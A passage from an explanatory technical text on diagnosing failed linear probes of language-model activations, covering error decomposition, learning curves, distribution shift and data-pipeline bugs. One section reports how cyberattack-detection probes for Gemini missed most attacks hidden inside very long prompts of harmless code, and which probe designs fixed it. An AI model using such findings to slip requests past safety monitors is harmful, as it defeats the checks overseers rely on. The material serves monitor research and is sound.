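| Overconfidence | low | high despite good accuracy | usually lower it | often raises it | varied |
| Different test distribution | low | low on the training source, high on the new one | help little if from the old source | helps little | can vary on the new source |
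| Information absent or out of reach | near H(C), unless memorised | near H(C) or above | no change | no change | similar |

When a probe has several sources of error, as in this case, its losses can mislead. The training loss was initially 0.41 and the loss on new texts 0.60. The exact solver lowered the training loss to 0.16, so its fairly high initial value came from unfinished training rather than a weak probe family. After this fix, the low training loss and the gap of 0.36 bits between the two losses look like the result of a shortage of labels alone. But the largest of the three errors is the approximation error, which doesn't show in the training loss because even a family too weak for the concept can fit 2,000 texts in 4,096 dimensions. It shows only once there are enough labels for the learning curve to flatten.

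More labels can also make a probe temporarily worse. Yan and colleagues describe learning curves whose error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Theory predicts this for the Fisher classifier, a difference-of-means probe that corrects for unequal noise. Its error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of coordinates. A researcher who went from 2,000 labels to 4,000 with such a probe on 4,096 coordinates might conclude that the new labels were bad. Yan and colleagues also found real datasets on which the error stayed high and then dropped suddenly, so a flat stretch doesn't always mean that more labels won't help.

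### When the test texts come from somewhere else

The split into three errors assumes that the training and test texts come from the same distribution. If they don't, the best linear probe for the training texts may be a poor one for the test texts, which adds a fourth error.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* contains a severe case. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts. They then hid requests for help with attacks in prompts filled with harmless code, in a test set designed to approach the model's limit of about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports these shares of missed attacks:

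| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The same type of probe on the same network missed almost nothing once its training included long prompts (last row). The 87.88% therefore can't be explained by missing information or a weak probe family, although an auditor who saw only that figure might conclude that the network loses track of a harmful request in a long prompt.

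Part of the low accuracy may come from the cutoff. The attention probe trained on short prompts flagged 0.0% of harmless long prompts, so its scores may have dropped on all long prompts. Taking the highest token score instead of a weighted average prevents dilution but raises more false alarms, because a long prompt has more tokens that could trigger one. One such probe missed no long attacks but wrongly flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team looked for probes that could train on short prompts and still work on long ones. A probe that took the highest average over short windows of tokens, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts.

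Texts can differ in task as well as length. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. They scored each probe by how well it picked out unreliable answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of data, and 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset from a different task. A top-layer probe scored 0.54 when trained and tested on the same kind of data, which looks only slightly worse. But when the probes were trained on several datasets from a different task, the top-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe scored 0.35. Linear probes trained and tested on each distribution separately did well, so the information was still there. Stacey and colleagues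 conclude that the relationship between the vectors and correctness had changed.

The researcher can run the same comparison. Suppose her linear probe has a loss of 0.60 bits on held-out texts from the source it was trained on and 0.95 bits on customer emails. She labels 2,000 emails and trains a new linear probe on them with the same code. If the new probe's loss on other emails is 0.62 bits, the change of source caused about 0.33 bits of the original probe's loss on emails. If the new probe's loss is also 0.95 bits, the emails are harder for this kind of probe, and she has to break down that loss separately.

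Some failures come from the data pipeline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could find the step at which a model's chain of reasoning fails. For about half of the chains, the code had read the vector for the final step from a position in an earlier step. The labels may also have been noisy, because they came from only 4 to 16 attempts to finish the reasoning from every second step. The paper concludes that the hidden states may still carry the information its probes did not recover. A learning curve or a wider probe would not have revealed the wrong position. Finding such an error requires printing a few texts along with the tokens whose vectors the code selects.

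### What failed probes cannot settle

If every probe still does no better than guessing after all these checks, that doesn't show the information is absent. Suppose two sources produce labelled vectors, and no vector occurs twice in a dataset. The first source labels each example with a fresh coin toss. The second uses labels that were fixed in advance by one coin toss for every possible vector. I(C;R) is zero for the first source and 1 bit for the second. Yet any dataset without repeats is equally likely under both, so no probe or estimator can distinguish them, however much computing power it has.

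Less extreme cases than a table of random labels have the same effect. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) cites a theorem that for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which its error approaches the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly. A researcher can plant concepts to show which structures her probes would have found. Each success narrows what could still be hidden, but she can't plant every possible structure.

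The same limit applies to the information that no probe has recovered in the worked case. Her best probe had a loss of 0.24 bits, and the lowest possible loss is supposed to be 0.09. Her only evidence that the vector contains the remaining 0.15 bits is the agreement among the people who labelled the texts and the theorem that the vector determines the text. If her pipeline had merged vectors by rounding or pooling, that information might be lost, and her probes would have given the same results.
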